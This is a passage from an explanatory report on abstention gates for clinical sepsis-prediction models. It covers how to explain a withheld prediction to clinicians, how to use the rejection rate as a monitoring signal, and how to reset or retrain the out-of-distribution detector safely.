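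Staff can act on a withheld prediction more easily if they are told the reason. If the message is "No prediction: no lactate in the past 12 hours", they can order a blood test, and if it is "lactate of 27 is outside the accepted range", they can call the laboratory. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest sorting indeterminate cases by whether the hidden risk score is high or low and whether much or little data is missing, with a recommended action for each type, such as ordering laboratory tests, but they did not test this. Matching reasons to actions would be easy for fixed rules. For a learned detector, the reason would have to come from the inputs that contributed most to the OOD score, and a nurse can't tell what to do next from "unusual combination of heart rate and lactate".

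The best evidence for showing the score with a warning comes from a study of flat prices rather than a clinical one. In the last experiment of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), 800 people estimated the prices of flats using a model based only on floor area and the number of bathrooms. Two of the flats had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Some participants saw a red message that said the combination was unusual and asked them to take it into account. Their estimates were significantly further from the model's mistaken price than those of participants who saw no message. Without the message, people who could see the model's formula did worse than those who couldn't, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout.

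Shashikumar and colleagues cite research of this kind as a reason to expect that just flagging outliers will help clinicians. But every warning in the experiment accompanied a bad prediction, so it was always right to disregard the model, whereas most of a gate's warnings would accompany good predictions.

Two medical projects, both dealing mainly with ambiguous cases, also let people see the AI's output. In a small pilot for *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024), a language model passed uncertain cases to people along with guidance, and every participant became more accurate, even though the model was sometimes wrong. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a monitor for CT scans that adds a confidence rating to the original result.

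None of these studies tested a simpler fallback score. Shashikumar and colleagues built a sepsis model from six vital signs, but only to compare it with COMPOSER. A fallback makes sense when it doesn't depend on whatever caused the rejection. If lactate is missing, a score based on vital signs can still work. For the infant, a vital-sign score developed on adults would be wrong for the same reason as the original model. The fallback therefore needs a written scope and its own gate.

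On this evidence, a hospital should always tell clinicians when it has withheld a prediction, give the reason if a fixed rule provides one, and add that the patient may still be at high risk. It should hide the score when the input data are wrong, because the score is meaningless. When the data are correct but the patient is unusual, nobody has shown whether clinicians do better with a flagged score or with none, and a hospital could randomise between the two to find out.

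### The rejection rate as a warning signal

The share of patients the gate rejects is available every day, long before anyone knows who developed sepsis or died. Suppose a hospital scores 200 new patients a day and normally rejects 5% of them, or 10. If patients arrive independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.1

A count of 20 or more is over three standard deviations above normal and worth investigating. If a laboratory starts sending lactates in mg/dL, the count will pass that limit on the first day. The hospital should count patients rather than hourly predictions, because one unusual patient can produce 24 rejections a day.

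Smaller changes take longer to detect. Suppose a new dialysis service adds a group that makes up 5% of the 200 daily patients, and the gate rejects 60% of them. The expected daily count rises only from 10 to 15.5, which will usually stay under the limit. Over a week, the hospital would expect 70 rejections without the new group, with a standard deviation of 8.2, but it would see about 108, too many to be chance.

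The total number of withheld predictions doesn't identify the cause of an increase, so staff should break it down by ward, laboratory, input and reason. A broken data feed tends to cause a sudden jump on every ward that uses it, with one input responsible for most of the high out-of-distribution scores. A new patient group tends to cause an increase on one ward, among patients whose individual values are correct.

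A fall in the rejection rate can be just as serious. If a feed stops sending lactate values and the software fills the gaps with averages, the gate will reject fewer patients. The hospital should therefore also track how many values are missing and the whole distribution of OOD scores.

No version of this signal detects concept shift, which can leave the inputs and the rejection rate unchanged. The hospital still has to compare predicted outcomes with observed ones, even though the observed outcomes are known only weeks later.

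A hospital can use the same records to check whether an abstention changes care. It can log the time from each abstention to the first examination, blood culture or antibiotic, and compare these times with those for similar patients from before it installed the model. This would test the assumption behind the gate using real patients, which the written cases could not do.

### When to reset or retrain the gate

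Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using weekly or monthly rates of indeterminate cases to trigger a planned change to the algorithm, such as retraining it on local patients. The right change depends on what staff find when they investigate.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Wrong unit or broken feed | Repair the feed and leave the gate alone |
| Harmless change in recording, such as a new analyser that reads slightly higher | Convert the values, or refit the detector after checking that the risk model's predictions still hold |
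| New patient group, accurate predictions | Add checked records from the group to the detector's training data and reset the threshold |
| New patient group, poor predictions | Keep rejecting the group until there are enough outcomes to retrain the risk model |
| New patient group, too few outcomes to judge | Keep rejecting the group and keep recording the hidden predictions |
| Steady rejection rate, but predicted and observed outcomes differ | Recalibrate or retrain the risk model |

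After retraining the risk model, the team has to review the detector and threshold too.

Automatically refitting the detector every month on whatever records arrived can make it accept data errors. In the crude score from earlier, lactate has a mean of 2.0 mmol/L and an SD of 1.5, so a wrongly converted lactate of 18 is 10.7 SDs from the mean and adds 114 to the score. Suppose that a tenth of last month's lactates were nine times too high because of the same unit error. In the new training data, the mean is 3.6 and the SD is 6.6, so a lactate of 18 adds only 4.8. If the patient's other two values are average, 4.8 is the whole score. The cut-off for rejecting 5% of patients with three independent, normally distributed inputs is 7.8, so the gate now accepts the record.

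Resetting only the threshold can fail in a similar way. If the software always sets it at the 95th percentile of recent scores, the gate rejects 5% of patients whatever happens, so the rejection rate is no longer informative. If a fifth of records contain an error and those records have the highest scores, the gate still passes three-quarters of the records with errors.

If the ward begins to admit infants, refitting the detector on all recent patients will also make it accept them, even though the risk model was trained only on adults.

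Updating the gate using only the records it accepted causes the opposite problem. Each new threshold removes the most unusual 5% of the familiar patients who remain. If the detector keeps ranking patients in the same order, the gate accepts 95% of the original population at first, 90% after one update and 77% after four. To avoid this, the team must return rejected patients' records to the training data once someone has confirmed that the values are correct and that the risk model works for similar patients.

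Leaving the gate unchanged forever is no safer, because it creates the same risk that Brown and colleagues warn of with an outdated auditor. If clinicians learn to trust any prediction that passes, new kinds of error will get through with apparent approval.

Before an updated gate goes live, the team can run it alongside the old one on recent records and review every kind of patient whose result changes. The team should also keep a permanent set of test cases that the gate must reject, such as infants, empty records and lactate values recorded in the wrong unit. If the updated gate accepts any of them while the risk model is unchanged, the new training data probably contained the same mistake.
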